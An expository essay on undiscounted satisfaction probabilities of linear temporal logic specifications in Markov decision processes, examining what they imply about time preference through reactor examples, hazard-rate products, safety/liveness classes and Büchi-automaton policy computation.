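# Time preference in undiscounted satisfaction probabilities of temporal-logic specifications

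## Temporal logic, satisfaction probability and utility

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for stating requirements on systems that run without a fixed end, such as operating systems, robots and industrial plants. When chance affects such a system, often no controller can guarantee that it meets the requirement, so engineers compare controllers by the probability that it does. That probability can serve as a utility, a number to maximise. Because the runs have no last step, anyone who uses it this way also takes some position on how much the timing of events matters.

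Suppose the owner of a chemical plant requires that the reactor never overheat and that the plant eventually deliver its output. The first requirement is an invariance, meaning that something holds throughout the run, and the second is an eventuality, meaning that something happens sooner or later. Pnueli (1977), who introduced temporal logic into the analysis of computer programs, reduced the prevailing notions of a correct program to these two kinds of requirement.

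### Traces and formulas

One run of the plant produces a trace, which is an infinite sequence of states. In each state, basic statements such as "the reactor is hot" and "the output is delivered" are either true or false. A run that stops can also be represented as an infinite trace by repeating its final state forever, as Alpern and Schneider (1985) do for terminating programs in *Defining Liveness*.

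An LTL formula combines basic facts using the ordinary "not", "and" and "or" and four temporal operators. X p means that p is true at the next step. G p means that p is true now and at every later step, and F p means that p is true now or at some later step. p U q ("p until q") means that q is true now or at some later step and p is true at every step before that. F and G can be defined from U, with F p short for "true U p" and G p short for "not F not p".

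The owner's requirement becomes G ¬hot ∧ F delivered, where ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". It is stricter than ¬hot U delivered, which also requires a delivery but allows the reactor to overheat afterwards. Many textbook control tasks have even shorter formulas. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, write balancing a pole on a cart as G up and driving an underpowered car to a hilltop as F goal.

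Operators can also be nested, and two nestings are common. GF p means that at every step there is still a p to come, so p happens infinitely often. An owner who wants deliveries to keep coming would ask for GF delivered. FG p means that from some point on, p is true forever. For example, FG up requires swinging a pendulum up and holding it there. FG p is stronger than GF p, and a trace that alternates forever between p and not-p satisfies only GF p. In *Decoupled Planning for Multiple Omega-Regular Objectives*, Avni, Henzinger and colleagues (2026) use the older names from automata theory, Büchi objectives for GF and co-Büchi for FG, and give the example of a robot that must patrol a location while returning to its charging station from time to time.

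### From policies to probabilities

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model in which an agent picks actions and each action leads to the next state with fixed probabilities. Suppose the plant has three states: running, delivered and overheated. The last two are final, and the reactor is cool in the delivered state. While the plant is running, the operator chooses among three actions.

| Action | Deliver | Overheat | Keep running |
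|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Slow | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.89 |
| Idle | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A policy is a rule that chooses an action after each history. The history matters because the best action may depend on something the current state no longer shows, such as which product a customer ordered many steps ago. Yang and colleagues point out that the best policy for an LTL requirement in general needs this memory, whereas a policy that maximises discounted rewards can use only the current state.

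Once the policy is fixed, each finite beginning of a trace has a definite probability. Under the policy "always fast", the beginning "running, running, delivered" has probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The set of all infinite paths that share such a beginning is called a cylinder set, and lecture slides for the probabilistic model checker PRISM use these sets as the basic events. Complements and countable unions of cylinder sets give the more complicated events. F delivered, for example, is the union over all n of the sets of traces that deliver at step n, and the set of traces satisfying G ¬hot is the complement of the set of those that overheat at some step. Exactly one probability measure on infinite paths agrees with the probabilities of all the finite beginnings. *MDP Optimal Control under Temporal Logic Constraints* (2011) uses that measure to define the probability that an MDP under a given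 policy satisfies an LTL formula.

For the plant, "always fast" satisfies the owner's requirement with probability 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.4² × 0.5 + …, a geometric series that sums to 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83. "Always slow" satisfies it with probability 0.1/0.11, or about 0.91. "Always idle" satisfies G ¬hot with certainty but never delivers, so it satisfies the whole requirement with probability 0.

The same quantity is an expectation. Let the function 1_φ take the value 1 on every trace that satisfies the formula φ and 0 on every other trace. Its average over the traces a policy produces is

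E[1_φ] = 1 × P(φ) + 0 × (1 − P(φ)) = P(φ).

This is the satisfaction probability. Yang and colleagues define it as one case of a general scheme. In that scheme, an objective is any (measurable) function from infinite state sequences to numbers, and the value of a policy is its expectation under that policy. The usual objective in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error, is another case. Its function adds up a reward for each state, multiplied by a power of a discount factor.

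### Expected utility with two levels of outcome

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines the expected utility of an act as the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that anyone whose preferences among gambles meet four conditions ranks those gambles by the expected value of some utility function. The preferences must be complete (any two gambles are comparable), transitive, independent and continuous. Independence means that mixing the same third gamble, in the same proportion, into two gambles never reverses their order. Continuity means that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. If A has utility 1 and C has utility 0, the utility of B is the probability of A in that gamble.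 Only the zero point and the unit of the utility scale are arbitrary.

The theorem places no restriction on what counts as an outcome, so an outcome may be an entire infinite trace, and a policy is then a gamble over traces. Give every satisfying trace the utility a and every violating trace a lower utility b. The expected utility of a policy is

a × P(φ) + b × (1 − P(φ)) = b + (a − b) × P(φ),

which rises with P(φ) and depends on nothing else about the policy. With a = 100 and b = −50, "always slow" scores about 86 and "always fast" 75, the same order as before. The converse holds too. Someone who maximises expected utility, who is indifferent among all the satisfying traces and among all the violating ones, and who prefers the first group to the second, must rank policies by P(φ).

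The indifference is the substantive assumption, and the four conditions do not require it. Under the owner's formula, a policy that idles forever and a policy that is certain to overheat the reactor both score 0. An owner who thinks an explosion is worse than a missed order distinguishes at least three levels of outcome, which the probability of this one formula cannot represent.

Many learning methods use graded scores instead, and these can rank policies differently. One such score, *robustness*, is positive on traces that satisfy a requirement, negative on those that do not, and larger in magnitude the wider the margin. *Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which derives rewards from robustness for tasks of limited length, proves that the expected score yields a bound on the satisfaction probability, but the bound is loose in stochastic environments. Suppose one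 policy satisfies the requirement with a score of 10 nine times in ten and otherwise fails with a score of −0.1, while another always satisfies it with a score of 1. The first has the higher expected score (8.99 against 1) but the lower satisfaction probability (0.9 against 1).

### What a finite prefix can settle

Formulas also differ in how much of a trace is needed to decide them. A prefix is the part of a trace up to some step, and the standard classification sorts formulas by what a prefix can establish, whatever follows it.

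Alpern and Schneider define a safety property as one for which every violating trace has a finite prefix that no continuation can repair. G ¬hot is a safety property, since no continuation can repair a prefix that ends at the first overheating. Alpern and Schneider's examples include mutual exclusion, the rule that two processes never enter a critical section of code at the same time.

A property is a liveness property if every finite prefix can be extended to satisfy it. F delivered is a liveness property because, however long the plant has gone without delivering, it may deliver at the next step. Program termination is another example. The good thing that a liveness property requires can also be an infinite collection of events, as in GF delivered, which requires infinitely many deliveries.

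A property is finitary if its truth is always settled within a fixed number of steps. Yang and colleagues' test is whether there is a horizon H such that any two traces with the same first H states either both satisfy the formula or both violate it. For example, "deliver now or at one of the next two steps", written in LTL as delivered ∨ X delivered ∨ XX delivered (where ∨ means "or"), is finitary with a horizon of three states. Adding a deadline therefore changes the class of a requirement. "Eventually deliver" is a liveness property, but "deliver within a hundred steps" is finitary. It is also a safety property, because any violation can be detected by the deadline.

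These tests consider all sequences of states, including ones that a particular plant cannot produce. Avni and colleagues define the classes relative to the paths of a given graph, which can change a formula's class. For example, F delivered is not a liveness property of the three-state plant's graph, because overheating is final and a path that has reached it has no extension that delivers. The discussion below uses the wider definition, under which the class depends only on the formula.

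For a basic fact p, a prefix that contains a p confirms F p, but no prefix can refute it. A prefix in which p fails even once refutes G p, but no prefix can confirm it. A prefix can neither confirm nor refute GF p, because every prefix can be continued with infinitely many p's or with none.

| Formula | Every satisfying trace has a prefix that confirms it | Every violating trace has a prefix that refutes it |
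|---|---|---|
| p ∧ X p | yes | yes |
| F p | yes | no |
| G p | no | yes |
| GF p | no | no |
| FG p | no | no |
| G ¬hot ∧ F delivered | no | no |

The owner's requirement, in the last row, is neither a safety nor a liveness property. It is not a liveness property because once the plant overheats, no continuation can satisfy it. It is not a safety property because a plant that idles forever violates it, yet every finite prefix of that trace can be extended to satisfy it. Such mixtures are common, and Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Their construction starts from the smallest safety property that contains the given one. This safety property also admits traces that violate the original property but whose finite prefixes can all be extended to satisfy it. The liveness property excludes exactly those traces. For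 the plant, the safety property is G ¬hot, and the liveness property excludes the traces that never overheat and never deliver. Only the trivial property, which every trace satisfies, is both a safety and a liveness property.

### Time preference

Time preference is how the value of an event depends on when it happens, other things equal. The economists Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, reserve the term for a preference for immediate over delayed utility. They use "time discounting" more broadly, for any reason to care less about a future consequence, including uncertainty about it and the chance that tastes will change.

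The model they review, which Paul Samuelson proposed in 1937, gives a stream of consumption the value

u(c₀) + λ u(c₁) + λ² u(c₂) + …, with λ = 1/(1 + ρ),

where u(c_k) is the well-being that consumption brings at step k, ρ is the discount rate and λ the discount factor, the number by which each further step of delay multiplies an event's weight. With λ = 0.99, a benefit of 1 counts for about 0.90 at a delay of ten steps and for about 0.00004 at a thousand.

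Uncertainty about whether the future will arrive can produce the same numbers. Suppose the plant's owner does not care when deliveries happen, but each step brings a 1 per cent chance that the authorities close the plant for good. A delivery planned for step k then takes place with probability 0.99ᵏ, so the owner will choose between early and late deliveries just as someone with λ = 0.99 and no fear of closure would. The economist John Rae noticed this effect in 1834. In a passage that Frederick and colleagues quote, he observed that people in dangerous occupations and unhealthy climates save less.

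In an MDP, the risk of closure belongs in the transition probabilities, as an extra state that the plant can enter and never leave. Time preference belongs in the utility that a person assigns to whole traces. To find it, one compares two traces that differ only in when one event happens, treating each trace as certain to occur. If a delivery is worth less at step 1,000 than at step 10, or an overheating is less bad, the utility function has a positive time preference. If the two traces have the same value, it has no time preference with respect to that event.

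## What an undiscounted satisfaction probability says about time

A utility of 1 for satisfying traces and 0 for all others implies a time preference for some formulas but not others. For the two simplest kinds of requirement, timing does not affect the utility.

### Violations and successes

Take G safe, where "safe" is a basic fact about the current state, such as the reactor being cool. Let T be the step of the first violation, with T = ∞ if there is none. The utility of the trace is

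1 if T = ∞, and 0 if T is finite.

A trace scores 0 whether its first violation comes at step 3 or step 3 billion. What happens after the first violation makes no difference either, so a plant that overheats for one step and then runs cool forever scores the same as one that stays hot.

This indifference to duration can change which policy ranks higher. Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017), in *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL*, describe an agent that should reach a goal without touching a bad state on the way (¬bad U goal). A detour takes it through a bad state for exactly one step and then to the goal. A gamble takes it to the goal cleanly with probability 1 − p, and with probability p traps it in a bad state forever. The detour satisfies the formula with probability 0 and the gamble with probability 1 − p, so the gamble ranks higher even at p = 0.99. Under discounted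 rewards with a discount factor of 0.8, being trapped forever counts as much as five bad steps, so at p = 0.3 the gamble is equivalent to 1.5 bad steps in expectation, compared with 1 for the detour. Littman and colleagues point out that the gamble is then not the better choice, however large the penalty for bad states.

For F goal, the scores are reversed. If T is now the first step at which the goal holds, the utility is 1 for every finite T and 0 for T = ∞. Yang and colleagues use an MDP in which one action moves the system to the desired state with probability p at each step and otherwise leaves it where it is. An agent that always takes this action reaches the state with probability 1 for any p above 0. The average wait is two steps when p is one half and a billion steps when p is one in a billion.

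Postponement therefore need not lower the satisfaction probability. In the three-state plant, the policy "idle for n steps, then always slow" satisfies the owner's requirement with a probability of about 0.91 for every n, because idling carries no risk and leaves the plant as it was. An owner could put off the start by one more day, every day, and no single postponement would lower the probability, but idling forever satisfies the requirement with probability 0.

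### Recurring and lasting conditions

Replacing any finite stretch of a trace with another of the same length does not change whether the trace satisfies GF p (p holds infinitely often) or FG p (p holds at every step from some point on). For example, a trace satisfies both formulas if p is false for the first billion steps and true ever after, and neither if p is true for the first billion steps and false ever after.

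The spacing of the events also doesn't affect whether GF p holds. A plant that delivers at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on satisfies GF delivered, even though the share of steps with a delivery tends to zero. It scores 1, the same as a plant that delivers at every step.

Early actions can still matter, because they affect which pattern the system ends up in. Suppose the plant has two start-up procedures. The quick one leads immediately to a steady cycle of deliveries with probability 0.9 and to a permanent jam with probability 0.1. The careful one takes a thousand steps, during which nothing leaves the plant, and then leads to the steady cycle with probability 0.99. The probability of GF delivered is therefore 0.9 under the quick procedure and 0.99 under the careful one. The thousand steps without a delivery do not lower this probability, but the initial choice of procedure changes it.

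The same point holds for the automata that researchers use to compute these probabilities. A Büchi automaton is a finite machine that changes state as it reads a trace, and it accepts the trace if it can visit at least one of its marked states infinitely often. *DeepLTL* (Jackermeier and Abate, 2024) expresses the satisfaction probability as the probability that the automaton does so. States that it visits only finitely often add nothing to this probability. Early steps affect the result for G safe only because the first violation sends the automaton to an unmarked state that it can never leave. For GF p and FG p, no prefix has such a lasting effect.

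### Formulas that fix dates

An LTL formula can refer to particular time steps, and so set a deadline, only by counting steps with the next operator, X. If a formula contains no X, repeating any state of a trace a finite number of times leaves the formula's truth value unchanged, so it makes no difference whether a wait lasts three steps or three billion.

With a deadline, the date matters only in whether it falls before or after the cutoff. Under "deliver within 100 steps", deliveries at step 1 and step 100 both score 1, and a delivery at step 101 scores 0. A formula with X doesn't have to favour early dates either. Under "no delivery before step 10, and a delivery at step 10", a delivery at step 10 scores higher than one at step 5.

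Almagor, Boker and Kupferman (2014), in *Discounting in LTL*, object that the X operator and deadlines only divide the future into finitely many zones, whereas the difference between near and far is a matter of degree. Their example is the requirement that every request eventually receive a grant or a denial. A system that answers at once and one that answers after long waits both satisfy this requirement, but Almagor et al. think a measure of quality should distinguish them.

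Kupferman, Piterman and Vardi, in *From Liveness to Promptness*, give a different reason to worry about the missing time limit. Designers tend to read "eventually" as "within some fixed but unknown limit", and in LTL that reading can be wrong. Their counterexample is a system with three states, in which q is true, false and true again. The system may stay in the first state for any length of time, then passes through the second once and remains in the third forever. Every run satisfies FG q, but for every k there is a run in which q becomes false later than step k. To add probabilities, suppose that the system leaves the first state with probability r > 0 at each step. FG q then has probability 1 for every r, while the average time before q becomes false is 1/r steps, which grows without limit as r shrinks.

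### No weight on the date

For G safe and F goal, then, the utility depends only on whether an explosion or delivery ever happens, not on when. It therefore reflects neither impatience nor a preference for delay.

For safety specifications, giving no weight to when a violation occurs also means giving no credit for how long safety lasted. A trace with a violation after three billion safe steps scores 0, the same as one with a violation after two. As the violation moves later, the trace matches a perfectly safe trace over a longer prefix, but its score stays at 0 while the safe trace scores 1.

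De Alfaro, Henzinger and Majumdar (2003), in *Discounting the future in systems theory*, start from the opposite judgment, that a potential bug in the distant future is less troubling than one today when a system never terminates. Someone who agrees but still maximises the probability of G safe has a utility function that does not match their preferences, whether or not the judgment is right.

### Trading delay against probability

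Suppose the owner must choose between two reactors. One has a 1 per cent chance of never overheating, and if it does overheat, it will do so tomorrow. The other is certain to run safely for a century and certain to overheat then. The probability of G safe is

0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0 = 0.01

for the reactor that will probably fail tomorrow, and 0 for the one that will last a century. The owner who maximises this probability takes the 99 per cent risk of an explosion tomorrow.

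Under an undiscounted satisfaction probability, a policy with any nonzero chance of permanent safety, even one in a billion, ranks above a policy that is certain to violate the specification at some finite time, however late. More generally, if a policy never violates the specification with probability q and otherwise violates it at step D, its score is q, regardless of D. An owner who ranks policies by this score would therefore give up any amount of delay for the smallest increase in q.

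A similar trade-off arises with eventualities. We can add a fourth action to the three-state plant, "very slow", which delivers with probability 0.001 and overheats with probability 0.00009 at each step. "Always very slow" satisfies the owner's requirement with probability 0.001/0.00109, or about 0.917, compared with 0.909 for "always slow". The average time until the plant delivers or overheats is about 917 steps instead of 9. Ranking by satisfaction probability therefore places "always very slow" above "always slow", even though it takes about a hundred times as long and gains less than one percentage point.

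Jackermeier and Abate note that a reward scheme designed to maximise satisfaction probability gives the same return for a task such as F a however many steps the agent needs. They write that, in practice, people often prefer policies that need fewer steps, even at a slightly lower probability of success, so they train their own agents on a discounted objective.

Uncertainty about when an event will happen also has no effect on the satisfaction probability, provided the event is certain to happen eventually. Economists call a gamble with a fixed prize and a random payment date a time lottery. DeJarnette, Dillenberger and colleagues (2020), in *Time lotteries and stochastic impatience*, point out that people who maximise expected discounted utility must be risk seeking over such lotteries. With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, a delivery at step 10 is worth 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, while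 an equal chance of a delivery at step 0 or at step 20 is worth about 0.56. Almost all the subjects in their experiment, which used real incentives, violated this prediction. Under F delivered, both arrangements score 1, so the timing risk neither raises nor lowers the score. Even a lottery that delivers at step 2 with probability 1/2, at step 4 with probability 1/4, at step 8 with probability 1/8 and so on scores 1, although its average wait is infinite.

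### When the hazard never falls

Few real systems have any chance of running forever without a fault, and for those that have none, G safe ranks nothing. To see why, let the hazard rate h_t be the probability of a violation at step t, given that none has happened before. The probability of staying safe through step n is

(1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − h_n),

and the probability of G safe is the limit of this product as n grows. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, use the product over a finite number of steps as the objective of a learning agent that can consult a human mentor. In their model, each factor is the agent's chance of avoiding irreparable harm at one step. Because each factor is conditional on there having been no earlier catastrophe, the product is exact even when the risks at different steps depend on one another.

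If the hazard is a constant h at every step, the product is (1 − h)ⁿ, which tends to 0 as n grows for every h above 0. It therefore tends to 0 both for a reactor with a constant yearly hazard of 1 per cent and for one with a constant yearly hazard of 0.01 per cent.

| Probability of no violation in | Hazard of 1% a year | Hazard of 0.01% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 years | 0.00004 | 0.90 |
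| 10,000 years | about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 0.37 |
| All future years | 0 | 0 |

The average time to a violation is 1/h, which is 100 years for one reactor and 10,000 years for the other. Making the reactor a hundred times safer therefore does not raise the probability of satisfying G safe. Littman and colleagues describe the same result for two actions that each keep a system in a good state with some probability per step. The actions are equally good if both probabilities are below 1, and one is better only if its probability is exactly 1.

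This also happens when the hazard varies, as long as every state the system can reach carries at least some fixed positive probability of a violation within some fixed number of steps. In *Risk-Averse ω-regular Markov Decision Process Control*, Ehlers, Moarref and Topcu (2016) simulate a robot that must patrol a grid of 70 by 40 cells without hitting a wall. Each attempt to turn fails with probability 0.2, and a robot that cannot turn reaches a wall within 35 steps. So at any moment, under any policy, the chance of a crash within 35 steps is at least 0.2³⁵, or about 3 × 10⁻²⁵. Ehlers and colleagues call this bound very conservative, and a risk that small would by itself allow about 10²⁶ steps of patrolling on average. But it still makes a crash certain in the long run, so careful and reckless policies both score 0.

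Ehlers and colleagues keep the infinite-horizon formula but change what the policy maximises. They score a policy by the highest p such that, from each goal it reaches, it gets to the next goal with probability at least p. A robot that is certain to crash eventually can still score well.

Two theorems extend the collapse to systems with continuous states, such as temperatures and positions. Tkachev and Abate (2012), in *Characterization and computation of infinite-horizon specifications over Markov processes*, call a set of states absorbing if the process, once inside, stays there with probability 1. They consider a process whose transition probabilities vary continuously with the state, and a safe region that is compact, which for temperatures and positions means bounded and including its boundary. The probability of staying in the region forever is 0 from every starting state exactly when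 the region contains no absorbing subset. For instance, if the reactor's temperature receives a normally distributed shock at every step, a large enough shock can push it out of the safe range from any temperature. The safe range then contains no absorbing subset, so G safe has probability 0 however good the cooling system is.

Tkachev and Abate also show that the probability of permanent safety can fall abruptly. They start with a process that has a positive probability of staying safe forever, then add a probability δ per step of a random jump that may land outside the safe region. The highest probability of permanent safety over all starting states drops from 1 to 0, no matter how small δ is.

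Wu, Ong and Xue (2026), in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, prove a version for systems under bounded random disturbances with an unknown distribution. Some starting state has a positive probability of staying safe forever if and only if the safe region contains a robust invariant set, which is a set that no possible disturbance, however unlikely, can push the system out of. Under the conditions of their theorem, a positive score for G safe therefore requires such a set, and the score depends on the probability of reaching it before leaving the safe region.

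### When the hazard falls fast enough

If the risk per step instead shrinks fast enough that the hazards h_t have a finite sum, and every h_t is below 1, then G safe has a positive probability even if every step carries some risk.

For two hazards a and b, (1 − a)(1 − b) = 1 − a − b + ab ≥ 1 − a − b. Repeating this step shows that the product of any number of factors 1 − h_t is at least 1 minus the sum of their hazards. Since the hazards have a finite sum, the hazards from some step m onwards add up to at most 1/2, so the product of their factors is at least 1/2. The finitely many factors before m are all positive, so their product is positive. The whole product is at least half of that product, so it is positive too.

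Conversely, if the hazards have an infinite sum, the probability of G safe is 0. Since 1 − h is at most e⁻ʰ, the product of the first n factors is at most e raised to minus the sum of the first n hazards, and this bound goes to 0 as n grows.

A hazard that tends to zero may therefore not be enough to keep the probability of staying safe forever above zero. If h_t = 1/(t + 1)², the hazards are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, ..., and the probability of staying safe through the first n steps is (n + 2)/(2(n + 1)), which tends to 1/2. If h_t = 1/(t + 1), the hazards are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, ..., and that probability is 1/(n + 1), which tends to 0. In the second case, the hazard averages about 0.65 per cent over the first thousand steps, but the probability of staying safe through all of them is about 0.1 per cent.

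Plaut and colleagues draw the same distinction for learning agents. Conventional guarantees let an agent make any number of mistakes, as long as its average loss per step goes to zero. Plaut and colleagues instead require the agent's total chance of avoiding catastrophe to approach the mentor's. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) uses the same product of survival chances and also requires the total chance of catastrophe, not just the average, to go to zero.

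The theorems about absorbing and invariant sets assume a compact safe region and rules of motion that stay the same over time. Falling hazards do not contradict these theorems, because a hazard that depends on the date breaks the second assumption. Making the date part of the state restores that assumption, but the safe region is then unbounded and so no longer compact.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, apply the continuous-time form of the result to human civilisation. If δ_t is the hazard rate of an existential catastrophe at time t, the probability that none ever happens is exp(−∫₀^∞ δ_t dt). This probability is positive if and only if the integral, the cumulative risk, is finite. In their basic model, where the hazard depends only on the level of technology, permanently stopping technological progress would hold the hazard at a constant positive level,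 which makes catastrophe certain however low that level is. A temporary acceleration of progress raises the probability of survival if cumulative risk is finite, but no temporary change in pace affects that probability if cumulative risk is infinite.

For G safe, the value of a temporary precaution therefore depends on the hazards long after it. Halving the hazard for the next thousand years leaves the probability at zero if the hazard afterwards stays at 1 per cent a year. If the later hazards have a finite sum, the same precaution raises the probability by a definite factor. The date of the precaution still does not matter, because the order of factors does not change a product. Swapping a 10 per cent hazard at step 3 with the hazard at step 3 billion leaves the probability of G safe unchanged.

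### Three policies for G safe

Three policies illustrate these differences. Policy A violates at step 1 with probability 0.5 and otherwise never violates. Policy B always stays safe for 99 steps and then always violates at step 100. Policy C has a hazard of 1 per cent at every step.

| Policy | Hazards | Average step of the first violation | Probability of G safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 at step 1, then 0 | infinite, since half the traces have none | 0.5 |
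| B | 1 at step 100, otherwise 0 | 100 | 0 |
| C | 0.01 at every step | 100 | 0 |

B and C both have probability 0, but for different reasons. C's hazards have an infinite sum. B's hazards sum to only 1, but one of its factors is 0, which is why the theorem requires every hazard to be below 1. B and C would still tie if B's violation came at step 3 billion or if C's hazard were one in a billion. A would still rank above both even if its chance of violating at step 1 were 99.9 per cent.

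## The case for leaving the probability undiscounted

The undiscounted satisfaction probability comes from program verification, which checks whether a design is correct. Vardi (1985), in *Automatic Verification of Probabilistic Concurrent Finite-State Programs*, modeled concurrent programs that make random choices and proved that the runs satisfying an LTL formula always have a well-defined probability. Courcoubetis and Yannakakis (1995), in *The Complexity of Probabilistic Verification*, worked out how much computation it takes to verify such programs. They call a program correct if almost all its runs satisfy the specification, that is, if the satisfaction probability is 1.

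### Correctness with probability one

Suppose two identical processes must agree on which of them goes first. They each toss a coin in every round until the results differ. The results could match forever, but this has probability 0, so F agreed holds with probability 1. Courcoubetis and Yannakakis mention this kind of use of randomness as one motive for the field, since some problems in distributed computing have no deterministic solution.

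Concurrent processes run at their own speeds, so the model leaves the order of their steps to a scheduler, which can base each choice on the whole history. Courcoubetis and Yannakakis count a concurrent program as correct only if it satisfies its specification with probability 1 under every scheduler. A scheduler may keep one process waiting while another takes a million steps. The number of steps in a run is therefore a poor measure of how long it takes, and a discount per step would penalize a program for the scheduler's choices.

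In a finite model, whether the probability equals 1 depends only on which transitions are possible, not on how likely they are. The coin-tossing protocol is correct with fair coins and with coins that land heads 99 times in 100, although the average number of rounds rises from 2 to about 50. A discounted value would change with the bias, which the designer may not know.

A policy in an MDP chooses actions just as a scheduler does, but an engineer wants the policy that maximizes the probability of φ, while a verifier looks for the scheduler that minimizes it. The minimum probability of φ over all schedulers is 1 minus the maximum probability of ¬φ, so both can use the same calculation.

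### A long run of unknown length

Nobody knows how long an operating system or a chemical plant will stay in service, so a fixed horizon or a discount factor would be a guess, and the guess could decide which policy ranks higher. The infinite horizon avoids the guess because a policy with a strictly higher probability of F goal also has the higher probability at every sufficiently long finite horizon. This is because the probability of reaching the goal within n steps rises towards the probability of ever reaching it. The same holds for G safe, where the probability of staying safe through step n falls towards its limit.

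In the three-state plant, "always very slow" has a slightly higher satisfaction probability than "always slow". The chance of having delivered is higher under "always slow" up to about 4,310 steps, and higher under "always very slow" at every longer horizon. An owner who expects the plant to run for millions of steps, and who cares only whether it delivers by the end, can therefore choose "always very slow" without specifying the exact number of steps.

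The owner does need to know that the run will outlast the crossing point, which differs between pairs of policies. If the chances of delivering and overheating under "very slow" were each a tenth of their present values, its satisfaction probability would stay the same, but the crossing point would move to about 43,000 steps.

### Equivalent formulas, equal values

Two formulas that are true on the same traces have the same probability under every policy, so all the classical equivalences of LTL carry over exactly. *Principles of Model Checking* (Baier and Katoen, 2008) has a section on these equivalences. One of them is F p ≡ p ∨ X F p, which means that p happens eventually if and only if it happens now or eventually from the next step on.

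Suppose instead that each step of delay under F multiplied the value by 0.9, while X left it unchanged. If p first happens three steps from now, the left side would be worth 0.9³, or 0.729, and the right side 0.9², or 0.81. Two engineers who wrote the same requirement in these two ways would get different scores, and perhaps different policies.

Other rules of logic and probability also hold without discounting. The probability of ¬φ is 1 − P(φ), and weakening a requirement never lowers its probability. If two teams separately show that the plant meets φ and ψ, each with probability 0.99 under the same policy, then it meets both with probability at least 0.98. Courcoubetis and Yannakakis rely on the formula's exact meaning in their algorithm for programs without a scheduler, which removes the temporal operators one at a time, adjusting the model at each stage, until only "and", "or", "not"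 and basic facts remain.

### Computing an optimal policy

When the MDP is finite and its transition probabilities are known, an algorithm can find a finite-memory policy that maximizes the satisfaction probability. One example is a five-state plant that makes two products, a and b.

| State | Action | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Cold (start) | Idle | stays cold |
| Cold (start) | Quick start | ready 0.9, hot 0.1 |
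| Cold (start) | Careful start | ready 0.19, hot 0.01, stays cold 0.8 |
| Ready | Make a | delivers a |
| Ready | Make b | delivers b |
| Ready | Rush a | delivers a 0.99, hot 0.01 |
| Delivering a, delivering b | Continue | ready |
| Hot | none | stays hot |

The owner wants both products to keep coming and the reactor never to overheat, which is G ¬hot ∧ GF a ∧ GF b.

The algorithm begins by translating the formula into a Büchi automaton. Three automaton states are enough here: "a due", "b due" and "failed". A delivery of a moves the automaton from "a due" to "b due", a delivery of b moves it back, and overheating moves it to "failed" permanently. The move from "b due" to "a due" is marked. Marking a transition instead of a state keeps the automaton smaller. A trace satisfies the formula exactly when the automaton makes the marked move infinitely often.

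The next step is to combine the plant and the automaton into a product MDP, whose states are pairs such as "ready, b due". Only six pairs can occur. The state now includes whether a product is due, so the agent needs no other memory.

The algorithm then looks for end components. An end component is a set of pairs, with some of the actions available in them, where the agent can stay forever and get from any pair to any other using only those actions. The product has three maximal end components.

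| Maximal end component | Actions that stay inside | Contains the marked move |
|---|---|---|
| Cold, a due | Idle | no |
| The four pairs in which the plant is ready or delivering | Make a, Make b, Continue | yes |
| Hot, failed | none needed | no |

"Rush a" belongs to none of these components, because it can move the plant out of the set and into the hot state. Inside the second component, the agent can satisfy the formula with certainty by always making the product that is due. The agent can also stay put forever by idling, but then it never makes the marked move.

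What remains is to maximise the probability of reaching the second component. Let x be that probability from the cold state. The three actions there give

x = max(x, 0.9, 0.19 + 0.8x).

Solving x = 0.19 + 0.8x gives the answer, 0.95. With the option to idle, which leaves x unchanged, the equation becomes x = max(0.19 + 0.8x, x). Larger numbers such as x = 1 also solve this equation, so the answer is its smallest solution. For bigger models, linear programming finds the smallest solution.

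The optimal policy repeats the careful start until the plant is ready, then alternates the products. It needs one bit of memory to record which product is due next. An operator who always took the same action in the ready state would never deliver b, or never deliver a, and would score 0. Baier and Katoen's chapter on probabilistic systems follows a similar order, from reachability to the limiting behaviour of MDPs and then to linear-time properties.

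Some formulas require a nondeterministic Büchi automaton. An automaton for FG p, for example, must guess at some point that p has failed for the last time. In an MDP such a guess may depend only on the past, because the future is still up to chance. Courcoubetis and Yannakakis show how to turn any Büchi automaton into one that is deterministic enough to use with an MDP. The translation from LTL and this construction can each increase the automaton's size exponentially, so the total time is doubly exponential in the length of the formula, but it is only quadratic in the size of the program. They prove that no algorithm can avoid the double exponential in general, and remark that programs tend to be large and specifications short.

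### Deadlines in the formula

An owner who cares about a deadline can write it into the formula. The automaton for "deliver within 100 steps" needs about a hundred extra states to count the steps, but the rest of the calculation stays the same. The owner can also set a deadline for one requirement and not another, as in "repair every fault within ten steps, and never overheat."

Defenders can add that a deadline is easier to check and dispute than a discount factor. An inspector knows what a repair crew must do to meet a deadline of ten steps, but λ = 0.97 gives no such clear requirement. Baier and Katoen also treat timing separately from the basic logic, with a chapter on timed automata and a section on reaching a goal within a cost limit.

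### Learning without a discount on delay

An agent that learns by trial and error does not know the transition probabilities, and most learning algorithms maximise discounted rewards. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, still aims to maximise the satisfaction probability, but calls earlier methods that guarantee this impractical because users cannot tell how to set the key parameters and the methods need too much data. Shao's algorithm is provably optimal and learns from less experience.

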